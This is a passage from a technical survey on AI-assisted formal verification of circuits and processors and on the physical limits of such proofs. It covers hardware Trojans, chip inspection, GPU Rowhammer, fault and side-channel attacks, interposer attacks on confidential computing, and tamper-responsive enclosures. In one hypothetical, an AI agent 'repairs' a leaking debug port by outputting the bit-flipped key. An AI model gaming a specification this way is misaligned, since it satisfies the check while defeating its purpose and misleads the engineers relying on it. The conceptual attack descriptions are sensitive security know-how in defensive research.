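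The agents connected the circuit to SoftFloat by devising two intermediate models. The first keeps the circuit's digit-by-digit method but uses ordinary whole numbers, replacing the partial answer *q* with 16*q* + 4*d*₁ + *d*₂ at each step. The second states what the floating-point standard requires, which is the exact quotient, correctly rounded. The agents then needed only three smaller proofs, showing that the circuit matches the first model, that the first model matches the second, and that SoftFloat also matches the second.

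An agent's first model is often wrong, so every model can also be run as a program and tested. For a unit that multiplies and adds in one operation, a million random tests exposed four mistakes in the agent's version of the standard before the agent attempted any proof. Without the intermediate models, the agents ran out of time on this unit and on the processor.

| Circuit | Lines in its Lean model | Commercial equivalence checker | AI agents | Lines of proof |
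|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point adder | 762 | 25 seconds | 8 hours | 1,826 |
| Floating-point multiplier | 1,318 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 8 hours | 21,782 |
| Floating-point divider | 2,233 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 11 hours | 35,026 |
| Combined multiply and add | 2,186 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 30 hours | 170,923 |
| Matrix unit from an Nvidia AI accelerator | 35,320 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 7 hours | 121,175 |
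| PicoRV32, a small RISC-V processor | 1,240 | Cannot express the problem | 13 hours | 77,580 |

For the adder, the older tool was more than a thousand times faster. On the other circuits, the agents took about a day to do work that used to take specialists months. These are still modest designs. PicoRV32 handles one instruction at a time, so it has no pipeline to complicate the proof. The method also works only for circuits with a single clock. The trusted base includes the tools that translate Verilog and C++ into Lean, which Cao and colleagues tested but did not prove correct.

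The processor proof exposed a real fault in PicoRV32. FENCE, the RISC-V instruction that forces memory accesses into order, has two unused fields that a processor must ignore. PicoRV32 treats one of them as a register number and writes 0 to that register. If a program puts 5 in register 1 and then runs a FENCE with a 1 in that field, the 5 is replaced by 0. Ordinary compilers leave the field at zero, where the fault does no harm, so normal programs would not reveal it. Because a processor with this fault does not match the official model, the finished theorem must either be about a repaired processor or exclude the FENCE instructions that trigger the fault, and Cao and colleagues do not say which.

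Companies are moving into the same area. Harmonic, which makes a proof-writing agent called Aristotle, announced in autumn 2026 that it was using the agent to verify software and hardware. Fonseca gives a software example, in which Aristotle fixed bugs in a C library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved a faster version equivalent to the original.

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) warns that people mean many different things by calling a system "formally verified". The table shows how much the main projects differ.

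| Work | What the proofs are about | Where the specification came from | Treatment of hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compiled code of 123 libraries | Mostly existing fuzz tests | Assumed correct |
| Kaashoek and Zeldovich | The xv6 kernel and a few programs | A new description of what may appear on the console | Assumed correct |
| Hickey | A compiler, a small operating system and parts of a chip | AI agents, working from Hickey's requirements | Partly proved |
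| Lyu and colleagues | Six small circuits | Mostly templates | Simple properties proved |
| Cao and colleagues | Arithmetic units and a small processor | Existing reference models | Proved at RTL |

### How a proof can succeed and mean nothing

People who spend years on a proof have many chances to notice that they are proving the wrong thing. An AI agent can finish overnight, so someone has to check separately that the theorem is the right one to prove.

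Suppose a chip stores a secret key, which its maker can read through a debug port until the chip is locked for sale. The specification is that the port never outputs the key while the chip is locked. The designer has forgotten to connect the lock, so the port still outputs the key on request after the chip is locked. A model checker ought to find the fault immediately, by finding a sequence of inputs that locks the chip and then reads the key.

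To check the chip in normal operation, an engineer tells the tool to assume that the reset line is always 0. On this chip, as on many others, 0 means "reset", so in every run that fits the assumption, the chip never starts and the port outputs nothing. The specification holds, and the tool correctly reports a proof. Engineers call such a proof *vacuous*, because it succeeds only by excluding the situations that matter. If the assumptions contradict each other, no run fits them, and the tool can prove any statement, including that the port always outputs the key.

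The engineer can catch this with simple checks. One is to ask the tool for a run in which the port outputs anything. The tool will find none, which shows that something is wrong with the assumptions. Another is to plant an obvious fault in the port's logic and check that the proof now fails.

With the assumption corrected, the tool finds the missing lock, and the engineer asks an AI agent to repair the design. The agent makes the locked port output the key with every bit flipped. This output never equals the key, so the new design meets the specification in every run, and the proof is not vacuous. But anyone can flip the bits back to recover the key. The specification should have required noninterference, which means that while the chip is locked, the port's output must be the same whatever the key is.

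Published work also contains empty theorems. One kind of supporting fact in Rtl2lean is that a circuit's update gives equal results when the states and inputs are equal. This is true of every mathematical function, so it would hold for any design, however faulty. The same paper gives an example of an invariant in which an 8-bit counter stays below 256, as every 8-bit value must. We therefore learn little about a design from the number of theorems a tool has proved.

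The xv6 theorem lists what the system may print on the console but does not require it to print anything, so a machine that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich address this with an ordinary test, in which they run xv6 in an emulator, type a command and see the expected reply.

### Where specifications come from

Many of the successes of 2026 began with a specification that someone else had already written. RISC-V has an official formal model, floating-point arithmetic has SoftFloat, and the libraries had fuzz tests. Theorem's *lf-lean* takes this approach furthest. AI models translated a textbook of 1,276 formal statements from Rocq to Lean and proved that each translation matched the original, so the source text served as the specification. The models translated and verified 97% of the statements without help. Theorem estimates that the verification would have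 taken people two and a half years of full-time work.

A new machine has no such original to match, and most existing ones have never had a formal specification either, as the title of Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* suggests. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty shifts to specifications, models and the choice of assumptions. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the cryptography company Succinct, supports this. Claude wrote the proofs with little supervision, but writing the definitions and theorems that people had to trust was harder. The work was still worthwhile because it exposed an error in 30 pages of mathematics. A protocol that was supposed to reveal nothing about a secret could reveal a very small amount.

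AI can also write specifications, and how much this matters depends on where they appear. The intermediate models in Cao and colleagues' proofs do not need to be trusted, because the final theorem is only about the circuit and the reference. A bad intermediate model can waste time or block the proof, but it cannot make a false theorem pass. A mistake in the reference, however, would carry over into the result. So would a mistake in the statement of a new safety rule, which has no higher-level specification and can be checked only against what people want.

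To make that last comparison easier, Hickey first writes the requirements in prose, has agents search them for gaps and contradictions, and settles the acceptance criteria before any work begins. Agents may not weaken a theorem to get it proved. For each specification they also write a simpler version, and Lean checks that the original implies it. A reader who relies on the simpler version may therefore underestimate what the agents proved, but cannot overestimate it. This helps when a statement is hard to read, but not when Hickey has forgotten a requirement. The only evidence that the method works comes from one expert's project.

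Public funders are backing the same division of labour. In 2026 the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, invited teams to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) quotes the call's premise that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This holds for proofs, which a checker can examine, but not for specifications that AI has written and nobody has reviewed.

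One of the funded projects, Keystone, aims to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once. A flaw there could let one customer see another's queries when both share a GPU. *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (Society Speaks, 2026) introduces a RAND survey of experts on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure AI infrastructure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, ranks the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It predicts that proofs will secure many vulnerable components but will not remove every risk.

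### Forecasts for whole chips

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance above 80% that a major company will have proved an entire chip correct by the end of 2027, with a caveat about specifications written by AI. The forecast looks reasonable for a microcontroller or a security chip, either of which would be enough to meet it. Agents have already verified a small processor against an official model in 13 hours, and Lee and Kang have shown that AI-assisted proofs can cover several out-of-order cores sharing memory.

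A data-centre GPU is much harder to verify. It has many clocks, a complicated memory system and analogue blocks, and its maker would need a specification for all of them. No public reference model exists for most of that behaviour. It therefore matters who writes the specification and what they base it on. An AI could write one by studying the design, but it might copy the design's mistakes into the specification, and the proof would then succeed despite them.

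Dickson argued in 2024 that AI would not help much with formal verification until it was too late. The record since then is strong evidence against this for programs and digital circuits. Within two years, AI had cut the labour of verifying a kernel by more than a factor of ten, with people still directing the work. But replacing machines takes longer than proving theorems about them. The AI that wrote the library proofs also found hundreds of bugs, and an attacker with a similar system can look for the same bugs in copies that nobody has updated. A fault in a chip is worse, because the owner often has to buy a new chip to fix it.

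The 2026 proofs also leave Dickson's doubts about modelling the physical world largely unanswered, because they are about programs and circuits, which have exact, machine-readable descriptions. Nobody has such a description of a valve that sticks or a reagent that has gone off, and making provers faster does not produce one.

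## Whether the manufactured chip matches the proven design

A digital circuit can be described exactly, but a customer who receives it in a sealed package cannot easily check that it matches the description. Dickson's fifth objection to provably safe machines concerns this gap. Suppose a DNA synthesizer comes with a proof that it cannot make harmful DNA, and the buyer's checker accepts the proof. The buyer still needs to know that the machine on the bench has the same transistors and wires as the one in the proof, with no defects and no back door. Checking this would take detailed design documents, a lot of time, and the means to take the machine apart down to its smallest parts. Dickson concludes that any guarantee about a physical machine has to come with intensive, continuous physical inspection, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues had hoped for guarantees that anyone could audit while trusting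 very little.

Remote attestation does not show that a manufactured chip matches the proven design, because a processor altered at the factory would still hold a real key and certificate and sign the right hash for the right program.

### From the RTL to the customer

*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual route from RTL to a packaged chip. Different teams, often at different companies, control the stages. The table lists who could make a malicious change at each stage and how engineers check the result.

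| Step | Result | Who could alter it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the RTL | Verilog files | Designers and suppliers of ready-made blocks | Proof against the specification |
| Synthesis | A list of gates | Designers, or anyone who has tampered with their tools | Equivalence checking against the RTL |
| Placement and routing | A layout file with the position of every cell and wire | Designers or a contractor | Equivalence checking of any reworked gates, and comparison of the drawn connections with the gate list |
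| Mask making | Stencils for printing each layer | Anyone who can change the file in transit or at the factory | The manufacturer's own inspection |
| Fabrication | Silicon chips | Factory staff | Electrical tests |
| Packaging | Sealed chips | Packaging staff | Electrical tests |
| Delivery | Chips in the customer's hands | Shippers and resellers, who could substitute other chips | Seals and records |

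The mathematical checks end at the layout file. Up to that point, each step produces a file that a program can compare with the one before. Afterwards the buyer can re-check the file it sent, but not the one the factory used. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that an outsider could exploit this by intercepting the layout file or breaking into the factory's storage, and a single employee could do so by editing the file.

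Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, rate the danger at each stage using scores that are only relative judgements. They give a score of 10 to a conspiracy of the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator (who combines blocks from different suppliers). The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. They consider the designer more dangerous because he or she knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that testers will almost never hit, whereas a manufacturer has to add hardware that an inspector might notice.

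For a chip with a complete proof, the order probably reverses. If the RTL is proved to follow its instruction set in runs of any length, it cannot contain a back door that violates the instruction set, however rare the trigger. The proof does not exclude back doors added by the manufacturer.

### Two published back doors

A *hardware Trojan* is a malicious change hidden in a chip during design or manufacture. Yang and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, built one called A2 into a small open-source processor and had the chip manufactured. A2 is a tiny analogue circuit that stores a little electric charge each time a rare event occurs. In normal use the charge leaks away, but a program that causes the event many times in quick succession builds up enough charge to switch the bit that records whether the program has the operating system's privileges.

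The attack worked on all ten chips that Yang and colleagues tested, at temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. Five ordinary benchmark programs never triggered it. Its circuitry took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area.

A proof about the RTL would miss A2 for two reasons. First, the attacker changes the layout but not the RTL, so the proof would still pass. Second, an RTL model has only stored bits and clock ticks, so it cannot represent a charge that slowly builds up and leaks away. In the model, only the processor's own logic can change the privilege bit, but A2 acts on the bit from outside that logic, like the technician who connected power directly to the laser.

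The other demonstration adds no parts and instead changes the chip's dopants, the small amounts of other elements that manufacturers mix into silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* that changing the dopants in a few transistors can permanently hold a gate's output at one value, while the wiring and the layers that inspectors normally photograph stay the same.

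They applied this to the design of the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The altered generator still passed its built-in self-test and a standard set of statistical tests, but each 128-bit output depended on only 32 random bits. An attacker who knew about the change and could try a billion possibilities a second would need about four seconds to try them all.

In a second case study, Becker and colleagues changed only the power consumption of two gates in an encryption circuit, so that someone measuring the power could recover the secret key. The altered circuit still computes exactly what its RTL specifies, so a theorem about the design's outputs, or the clock ticks at which they appear, would also be true of the altered chip.

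Dopant changes are very hard to see, but ordinary tests are more likely to expose them, because it is difficult to build a complicated trigger by only modifying existing circuits. A2 has an elaborate trigger that tests are unlikely to set off, but it adds circuitry that an inspector could find.

Both come from university laboratories. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice. This is only mildly reassuring, because a good Trojan would pass manufacturers' usual tests. The lack of reported cases also leaves inspectors with little evidence about how many altered chips to expect.

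### Ways to inspect a finished chip

Manufacturers routinely feed test inputs to finished chips and compare the outputs with the right answers. This finds accidental defects, but it can miss a Trojan designed to stay inactive until the chip receives an input that the tests don't include.

An *electrical fingerprint* is a record of a chip's power use, signal delays or other physical behaviour. An inspector compares it with the fingerprint of a chip known to be good. The test leaves the chip intact, so a buyer can check every chip, but the buyer first needs a trustworthy one for comparison. One solution is to record the fingerprints of a few chips and then take those chips apart to confirm that they match the layout.

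Fingerprints also miss small changes. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), fingerprints typically reveal a Trojan only if it is at least a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of the size of the original design. In simulation, A2's trigger used at most half a microwatt. The processor used about 20 milliwatts, or 40,000 times as much, and the power measurements varied by up to 3 microwatts. Designers can build detectors into the chip to pick up subtler changes, but a malicious manufacturer can alter the detectors too.

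Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so an infrared camera can photograph the circuits through the back of the chip without damaging it. The light's wavelength is more than 1,000 nanometres, far larger than the details of a modern chip. The image can therefore show whether large blocks are in the right place, but it blurs individual gates. X-rays can produce much sharper three-dimensional images, but Dorschel and colleagues note that this has so far required a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator.

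An inspector can see individual gates with more ordinary equipment, a scanning electron microscope, but the process destroys the chip. The inspector grinds and etches away the silicon from the back until the lowest layer is exposed, takes thousands of overlapping pictures, joins them together and compares them with the layout.

### Red Team against Blue Team

Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this last method on four chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). Each chip came from a different generation of manufacturing technology (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres), with smaller numbers meaning smaller details. Moos had designed the chips and had them manufactured during his doctoral research.

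The researchers could not add Trojans to finished chips, so a Red Team instead changed ten randomly chosen places in each layout file, making the real chip differ from its supposed design. In four of these places, the chip had a working cell where the file showed only filler, and in the other six it had a different cell from the one in the file. The Blue Team then had to find the 40 differences among 3.4 million cells.

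| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The Blue Team found 37 of the 40 differences and raised 517 false alarms, few enough for a person to check by eye. Dirt caused some of the errors. On the 28-nanometre chip, a speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023). The university expects better results from a clean room and microscopes built for photographing chips.

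These results are encouraging for small chips. The method would probably find an addition like A2, since the Blue Team found all 16 added cells. But the areas examined were only one or two square millimetres. At the imaging rate for the 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would need more than three years to photograph a large data-centre chip of about 800 square millimetres. Such a chip would also have much finer details.

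The Red Team also chose its changes at random, whereas a real attacker would choose the ones hardest to see. Dorschel and colleagues returned to the same images to find out which changes those are. Designers assemble chips from a library of *standard cells*, ready-made patterns for gates and other small functions. Inspectors tell the cells apart in the images mainly by bright dots, which mark tiny vertical connections.

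In the 28-nanometre library, five pairs of cells with different functions had identical patterns of dots. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one such pair each, and the 65-nanometre library had some nearly identical pairs. Most of these pairs were opposites, such as a cell that passes on its input and one that inverts it. Sharper pictures of the same kind would not distinguish cells with identical patterns. Microscopy that reveals dopants might distinguish some of them, but would be expensive to apply to a whole chip.

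Dorschel and colleagues laid out Ibex, the processor core used in several of the proofs described earlier, and swapped two or three of its cells for lookalikes. In simulation, every program then ran with full privileges. Every proof about Ibex's RTL would remain valid, even though a chip made from this layout would fail to enforce its protection rules. The researchers did not manufacture this version, and a simple test would expose it, because any program could do things that the processor should forbid. A version activated only by a trigger would need many more swaps.

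The same work also improved the detector. By comparing the positions of the dots, it found all 24 replaced cells from the 2023 experiment, including the three that the Blue Team had missed. False alarms for replaced cells at 28 nanometres fell from 343 to 91. At 65 nanometres they rose from 6 to more than 5,000, because the program counted bright flaws in the images as dots.

### How many chips to destroy

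Examining a chip under the microscope destroys it, so a buyer can inspect only a sample. One chip may be enough if the attacker changed a mask, since the factory prints every chip in the production run through the same masks. The buyer needs a larger sample if only some chips are altered, for example because someone mixed in chips made from a second set of masks.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 chips are altered, which is 1%. The chance that the first chip inspected is good is 9,900/10,000. If it is, the chance that the second is also good is 9,899/9,999, and so on. For a sample of *n* chips, the chance of missing every altered one is slightly less than 0.99^*n*. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the buyer needs this to be at most 0.05:

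*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298

The exact calculation gives 294, so the buyer has to destroy about 300 chips, or 3% of the order. Photographing them at 36 hours each would take one microscope about 15 months.

This assumes that the inspector always recognises an altered chip. If each altered chip has one replaced cell and the inspector finds it only half the time, as the Blue Team did at 28 nanometres, the sample has to be nearly 600 chips. If the change is invisible to the microscope, no sample is large enough. The buyer also has to choose the sample at random, since a dishonest supplier would hand over only good chips.

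Sampling gives much weaker protection to a single targeted device. If only one chip in a batch of 10,000 is altered, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it, and raising that chance to 95% would require destroying 9,500 chips. A buyer with only one machine cannot use this method, because the inspection would destroy the machine's chip.

A large buyer can make targeting harder by assigning chips to machines at random after delivery, so that an attacker at the factory doesn't know which chip will end up in the target. To have a 1% chance of reaching it, the attacker must alter 100 of the 10,000 chips, and a sample of 300 would probably expose this. To have a 50% chance, the attacker must alter half of them, and a sample of five would find an altered chip about 97% of the time. Random assignment doesn't protect against someone swapping the chip once it is in the machine, which requires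 seals and tamper detection.

### Design for transparency

Tegmark and Omohundro anticipated part of this problem. They use A2 as their example of a flaw that someone could introduce to defeat a security proof, and suggest provably protected manufacturing and then a secure record of where each chip has been. They also want hardware that is easier to inspect. Under "Design for Transparency", as they call it, engineers would design a device so that the available sensors are guaranteed to detect any physical change above a certain size. They posed this as a research problem in 2023 and did not offer a design that achieved it.

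The closest attempt so far is a small change to the cell library. For their 28-nanometre version of Ibex, Dorschel and colleagues stopped the design software from using any of the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. Area, timing and power each got worse by less than 0.05%. An attacker could still insert one of the forbidden cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. Dorschel and colleagues want manufacturers to ensure that no two cell types in a library share a pattern of dots.

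This would come close to the kind of guarantee that Tegmark and Omohundro want. If all the patterns differ and the pictures are good enough, replacing one standard cell with another always leaves a visible difference. But the adversary model covers only swaps between cells from the same library, not dopant changes or custom circuits like A2. The guarantee also covers only the chip that the inspector destroyed. Other researchers have proposed cells with built-in optical marks that show up in infrared light, which would let a buyer check chips without destroying them.

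Designers can also try to leave an attacker no room to add anything. In a contest described in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totalling 23 chip designers tried to protect layouts for a 7-nanometre process against three attackers. Even the most optimised layouts still had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

Protecting the manufacturing process is easier to start on. Dorschel and colleagues recommend signing layout files so that the factory can detect changes made in transit, restricting who can open them, and logging every edit. These measures are cheap and would stop many outsiders. But the buyer must still trust the people who run the factory, and no manufacturer has yet offered anything like a proof that its production line makes only what the layout file describes.

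## Physical attacks and tamper detection

A chip can match its proven design exactly and still malfunction, because the RTL represents every stored bit as a 0 or 1. In silicon, the bit is a charge or a voltage. Heat, radiation, an unsteady power supply or activity in a neighbouring circuit can alter it, and someone with the right instrument can measure it.

### Flipping bits in memory

In main memory, the electric charge in a tiny cell records whether a bit is 0 or 1, and the chip arranges these cells in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every row regularly, at least every 32 milliseconds for the GDDR6 memory on many graphics cards. Rowhammer attacks access some rows so often that cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge before the next refresh. The attacker can do this by running a program, without physical access to the machine.

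Researchers had attacked the memory of ordinary processors this way for about a decade before *GPUHammer* (2025) reported the first such flips on a separate Nvidia graphics card, the A6000. About 16 flips per gigabyte were enough to make AI models less accurate. Nvidia advised owners to turn on error correction, which stores extra check bits alongside the data.

Suppose a memory with error correction stores a 0 as 0000 and a 1 as 1111. If one bit of 0000 flips, the result is still closer to 0000 than to 1111, so the memory can repair it. Two flips give something like 0110, which is equally far from both, so the memory can detect the error but not repair it. Three flips give something like 0111, which the memory wrongly "repairs" to 1111. Nvidia's cards use a code that needs fewer extra bits but has similar limits. One can prove that such a code always returns the right data provided that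 at most one bit in each block has flipped.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed that hypothesis to be false in *GPUThor*. With error correction off, they caused 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards, up to 23,500 times as many as *GPUHammer*. In the parts of memory they sampled, 387 blocks had two flips and two blocks had three. With error correction on, they crashed an A6000 about once an hour. They also showed that an ordinary program could take full control of the computer, partly because the card keeps using corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds after it detects a double error.

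According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026), no patch exists, and a complete fix would need stronger error correction or other defences built into future memory. Nvidia found no bit flips under the same access patterns in HBM2e, a type of memory used in data-centre chips, so the result may not apply to those chips. A formal model of these effects, which Omohundro has suggested building, would also have to include the memory's built-in defences. Manufacturers don't publish how these defences work, and earlier researchers guessed wrong about them.

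### Induced faults and power use

A *fault attack* makes a chip carry out a step wrongly, for example by briefly disturbing its supply voltage. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a technical report on hardware that could enforce rules on AI chips, describes the check of a program's signature at startup as a common target. If the check goes wrong, the machine may start a program it should have refused.

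Designers often defend against injected faults by repeating important steps, and a model checker can test the defence if the model includes faults. Suppose the attacker can flip any one stored bit, once. The chip checks the signature twice, stores the two results separately, and sets a "start" bit only if both are 1. The model checker would confirm that flipping one result is not enough. It would also find that flipping the "start" bit itself still works, so the designer has to duplicate that bit too. The finished theorem covers only one flip, and only experiments on the real chip can show how hard it is to cause two.

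Attacks on memory generally require less of the attacker than fault attacks do, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). The paper's attack uses only software to extract the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors, so the assumption that a signing key never leaves the chip can fail even if nobody opens the machine.

Power use can also reveal secrets. A circuit uses energy when its bits change. If a chip loads a secret byte into a register that held eight 0s, the energy depends roughly on how many 1s the byte contains. An attacker who learns that the byte contains four 1s has narrowed 256 possible values to 70. Switching also gives off weak radio waves, which someone nearby can record. Proofs of noninterference usually leave both power use and radio waves out of *O*, the record of what the attacker observes.

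Engineers can add an estimate of power use to *O* and design the circuit so that this estimate doesn't depend on the secret. One technique, *masking*, replaces a secret bit *s* with two bits, a random bit *r* and *s* XOR *r*. Each is 1 half the time whatever *s* is, so measuring either one alone reveals nothing about *s*. A tool can prove that no single wire in a design reveals anything about *s*. But an attacker may combine measurements of both bits, and neighbouring wires in the real chip may affect each other in ways the model omits, so someone still has to measure the finished chip.

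### The 2025 attacks on confidential computing

Companies sell *confidential computing* as a way to run a program on someone else's computer without trusting its owner. The processor encrypts the program's memory, keeps other software out and lets the customer check what is running through remote attestation. The protected area is called a *trusted execution environment*. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

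Three attacks published in 2025 used an *interposer*, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module, to watch or redirect the data passing between them.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, which makes two memory addresses point to the same location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an unprotected address. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only monitors the encrypted traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that WireTap's developers extracted an SGX attestation key from a machine "in fully trusted status". Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the two teams' interposers at $50 to $1,000.

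*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended WireTap's approach to newer servers with DDR5 memory. Earlier work had estimated that the equipment for this would cost about $170,000, but the team needed less than $1,000, using second-hand parts and simple soldering irons.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under 50 euros | Protected memory on Intel and AMD servers, which the attacker could read, and on SGX also change |
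| WireTap | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | SGX attestation, through a stolen key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | SGX and TDX attestation, and the secrecy of keys inside SEV-SNP |

Chuang and colleagues could use a key stolen from one Intel machine to sign a false statement that any other machine was protected. They could also present a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. A customer's check would then pass even though the work ran on an unprotected GPU.

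Researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, on AMD processors, even though the code involved was constant-time. The leakage contract behind such code excludes encrypted data on the memory bus from what the attacker can see.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to deterministic encryption. While the key stays the same, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An observer can therefore see when a value repeats and, if there are only a few possible values, work out which one was written. An older version of SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel changed the design to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, and has said it cannot fix current processors with a microcode update.

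The manufacturers had excluded such attackers from the start. Intel (2025) cites a 2021 document that put such physical attacks outside SGX's protection, and did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM as a vulnerability. It recommends an extra integrity check, available on newer processors, against attacks that redirect addresses. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the exclusion unchanged. AMD also plans no mitigation, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia does not claim its confidential computing resists sophisticated physical tampering either.

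These exclusions are reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre's staff and worries mainly about hackers. But many blockchain services accept any machine that passes attestation, wherever it is and whoever owns it. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, which a machine's owner can easily get.

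Some services have responded by checking that a machine is in a known data centre, as Proof of Cloud does, or by keeping an allowlist of individual processors in secure places. Both measures rely on the people who run the building, so they would not help to enforce a rule against those people.

### Enclosures that erase their keys

A *tamper-evident* device shows signs of damage after someone opens it. This is enough if an inspector will check the device in time to act. A *tamper-responsive* device reacts to tampering by itself, usually by erasing its secret keys, which is called *zeroisation*.

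IBM's 4769, a plug-in card that banks and governments can use to protect cryptographic keys, is a tamper-responsive device. Protection of this kind works as follows:

1. The manufacturer seals the circuits inside an enclosure, often with a fine mesh of conducting wire in its walls.
2. The device generates a secret key, and the manufacturer certifies the matching public key.
3. The secret key stays in memory that needs constant power. A battery supplies this memory and the sensors when the machine is off.
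4. The sensors monitor conditions such as the mesh's electrical resistance, the temperature and the supply voltage.
5. If a reading leaves its permitted range, a circuit erases the memory.
6. The device can no longer sign messages, so it cannot pass itself off as intact.

IBM (2021) warns that the 4769 card becomes permanently inoperable if a sensor is triggered "by tampering or accident". An earlier card also permanently disables itself at temperatures outside about −38 to +90 °C, according to IBM's *PCIe Cryptographic Coprocessor*.

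Petrie and Aarne describe an alternative that needs no battery. The device calculates its key from the exact electrical properties of its own enclosure, so damaging the enclosure destroys the key. But calculating the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop some attacks unless the device also has active sensors.

AI chips are harder to enclose because they give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid must carry out through the enclosure. Erasing a key also does not stop the owner from using the chip unless the chip needs the key to run. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider ways to destroy the chip itself, such as a stored charge that burns out its circuits.

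### The levels of FIPS 140-3

The US and Canadian governments certify cryptographic devices under FIPS 140-3, a standard with four levels. The table draws on AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024) for physical protection and on a summary by the testing laboratory atsec (2019) for leaks through power use and radiation.

| Level | Physical protection | Leaks through power use and radiation |
|---|---|---|
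| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts | Maker documents any defences |
| 2 | Opaque covering that shows signs of tampering | Maker documents any defences |
| 3 | Strong enclosure, with erasure if someone opens a cover or door, and protection or testing against abnormal voltage and temperature | Laboratory tests the defences |
| 4 | Detection and erasure over the whole enclosure, with active protection against abnormal conditions and induced faults | Laboratory tests the defences |

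A certificate at any level is much weaker than a proof. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) describes the main aim as making an attack cost more than the attacker could gain, and warns that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". Level 4 comes closest to formal verification, because developers must write down what should be true before and after each component runs, though they do not have to prove that these conditions hold.

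The 4769 is rated level 4, the highest level, under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. That version put attacks such as power analysis in a category called "mitigation of other attacks", which IBM's security policy for the card marks as not applicable. The card's rating therefore did not depend on resisting such attacks.

Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale in 2025 with the top rating, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think a nation-state could probably defeat the best enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. There isn't enough public information to tell whether they are right, because manufacturers keep their designs secret and a government that succeeded would have little reason to announce it.

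### What a proof of tamper detection would state

Omohundro describes hardware that would sense any physical tampering and erase its keys. Proving that such a device protects its keys requires two statements. Let *d* be the time erasure takes.

- **Response:** if any sensor raises an alarm at time *t*, every bit of the key is 0 by time *t* + *d*.
- **Detection:** in every attack that the adversary model allows, some sensor raises an alarm at least *d* before the attacker could read the key.

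Together, the statements imply that no attacker in the model ever reads the key. The response statement is about a digital circuit, so engineers can prove it with the tools they already use.

Suppose the key fills eight words of memory. An alarm sets an "erasing" bit, which no software can clear, and a counter *c* starts at 0. At each tick, the circuit writes 0 to the next word and adds 1 to *c*. While the erasing bit is set, the circuit blocks every other write to the key. The invariant is that the first *c* words are 0. This is true at the start because *c* is 0, and each tick preserves it. The whole key is erased after eight ticks, or 0.8 microseconds at 10 million ticks a second.

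Even this proof depends on physical assumptions. The circuit must stay powered and working during the attack, and the memory must actually lose its contents. Very cold memory can retain data for a while after losing power, which is a good reason to include a low-temperature alarm.

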